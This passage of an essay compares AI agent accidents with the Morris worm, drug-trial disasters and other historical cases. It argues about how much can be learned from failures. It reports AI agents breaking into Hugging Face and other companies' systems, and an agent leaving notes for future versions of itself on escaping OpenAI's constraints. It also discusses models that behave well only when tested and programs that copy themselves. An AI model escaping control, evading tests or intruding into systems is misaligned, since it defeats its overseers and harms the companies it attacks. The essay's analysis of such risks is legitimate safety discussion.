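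In a more hopeful reading published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a historian of hacking compares the Hugging Face break-in with the Morris worm of 1988. People learned from the worm without suffering much harm. It came from inside the country, it was an accident, and experts could take the program apart to see what it did. The historian calls accidents that experts can study this way a gift, because they let people prepare for deliberate attacks. The historian also argues that the messages OpenAI's agents left one another deserve the same close study as Morris's code.

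The history after 1988 also shows how slowly an institution can grow. The government announced the response team CERT five weeks after the worm, and it began with four part-time workers, some with no background in security. The historian cites research by Rebecca Slayton and Brian Clarke, who found that the hardest problem in the following years was trust. A few people who knew one another's phone numbers had stopped the worm, and that method did not work for a worldwide commercial network. When the Melissa virus struck in 1999, large parts of the world were still outside the system. Building the system took until about 2005, and the historian doubts that there will be so much time with AI.

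A clear cause seems to matter most in whether an accident leads to safety rules, since none followed the 1977 influenza epidemic, whose cause is still disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about social media, where regulators have acted slowly partly because it is hard to show which harms the companies caused.

In the Hugging Face accident, OpenAI identified its own agents within about nine days and had records of what they wrote, but specialists still disagree about the lesson. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whom Alexander quotes, suspects that OpenAI had not given some of the models any alignment training. If he is right, the accident is little evidence of whether such training works, and people who cite it as proof that it fails may later look foolish.

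Yudkowsky and Soares add that an easily understood accident helps only people who are ready to use it. They point to experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which continued largely unrestricted as of August 2025 although many experts thought such work might have caused the Covid-19 pandemic. The thalidomide scandal, by contrast, helped bring about the American drug law of 1962, which supports their claim because Senator Kefauver already had a bill waiting when the scandal broke.

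### The same risk with more people exposed

Learning from accidents also requires that enough people survive them. A calculation with the figures for drug trials shows how much this matters. About one in 1,550 first-in-human trials in Europe ended in disaster. Suppose that developers tried out 100 new systems of some kind, each with that risk in its first trial. The chance of at least one disaster would be

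1 − (1 − 1/1,550)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.06,

or about 6 per cent. This is an illustration and not an estimate for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no useful class of similar past events from which to calculate such a probability, and drug trials are certainly not one.

If each disaster harmed six volunteers, the expected number of people harmed across all 100 trials would be about 0.4. Most people would accept that in exchange for 100 new drugs. If a disaster killed everyone, the same 6 per cent chance of a disaster would mean an expected toll of about 500 million out of eight billion. To reduce the chance of a disaster across the 100 systems to one in a million, developers would have to reduce the risk in each first trial to about one in 100 million, and no number of earlier first trials could confirm a figure that low.

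While the survivors of the London trial recovered in hospital, regulators began work on new guidelines. A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to write new rules. It would also leave nobody to study the historical record, so the absence of such a disaster from the record is poor evidence that one can't happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by emphasising many layers of defence. An AI failure could reach everyone only if a long series of other protections also failed, so the true risk might be tiny. However, this holds only if the layers fail independently, and the safeguards in the 2026 tests that shared one contractor did not fail independently.

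### Where the comparison fails

AI is easier to test than the earlier technologies in several ways. A run costs little and doesn't require putting a tester in physical danger. Six unharmed volunteers are weak evidence that a drug is safe, but if an AI model completes 100,000 runs without a harmful action, the true rate of harmful actions under those conditions is very probably below one in 33,000. Investigators can restart a model from a point before its accident as often as they like. A developer can also withdraw a faulty model everywhere at once if it runs only on computers the developer controls.

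Being able to run many tests easily is an advantage only if the tests are isolated from the outside world. Otherwise even a tiny risk per run adds up, as Anthropic's records showed. No series of nuclear experiments or rocket launches included as many runs in which a rare failure could occur as AI testing does.

Copying makes AI more dangerous than most of the technologies in this history. A burst in a reactor or a fire in a sealed cabin eventually ends by itself, but a program that copied itself to outside computers could continue indefinitely, and every copy would have all the abilities of the original. Faults may also spread without copying. Alexander cites a Reuters report that one agent left notes in OpenAI's systems, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints. In the usual models of reliability growth, only the engineers learn from each trial,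 but notes like these would let the system under test learn too.

An AI system could conceal a fault by behaving well during tests, which has no real counterpart in the earlier cases. Managers hid accidents and operators falsified logs, but plutonium behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it. Suppose that 100 AI systems enter testing. Fifty have faults that the tests reveal, 49 are sound, and one is dangerous but behaves well whenever it is tested. Removing the 50 faulty systems is a large gain in safety. But the dangerous system is now one of 50 instead of one of 100, so the share of systems with a concealed danger has risen from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, and more tests of the same kind would not lower it.

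That example assumes perfect concealment, which may be unrealistic. Developers can look inside a model, and they can try to design tests that it can't distinguish from ordinary work. In Anthropic's accidents, models mistook real companies for part of a simulation. A model that can't tell tests from real work can't reliably limit its bad behaviour to real work. This safeguard may weaken as models improve, and it didn't protect the companies whose systems the models broke into.
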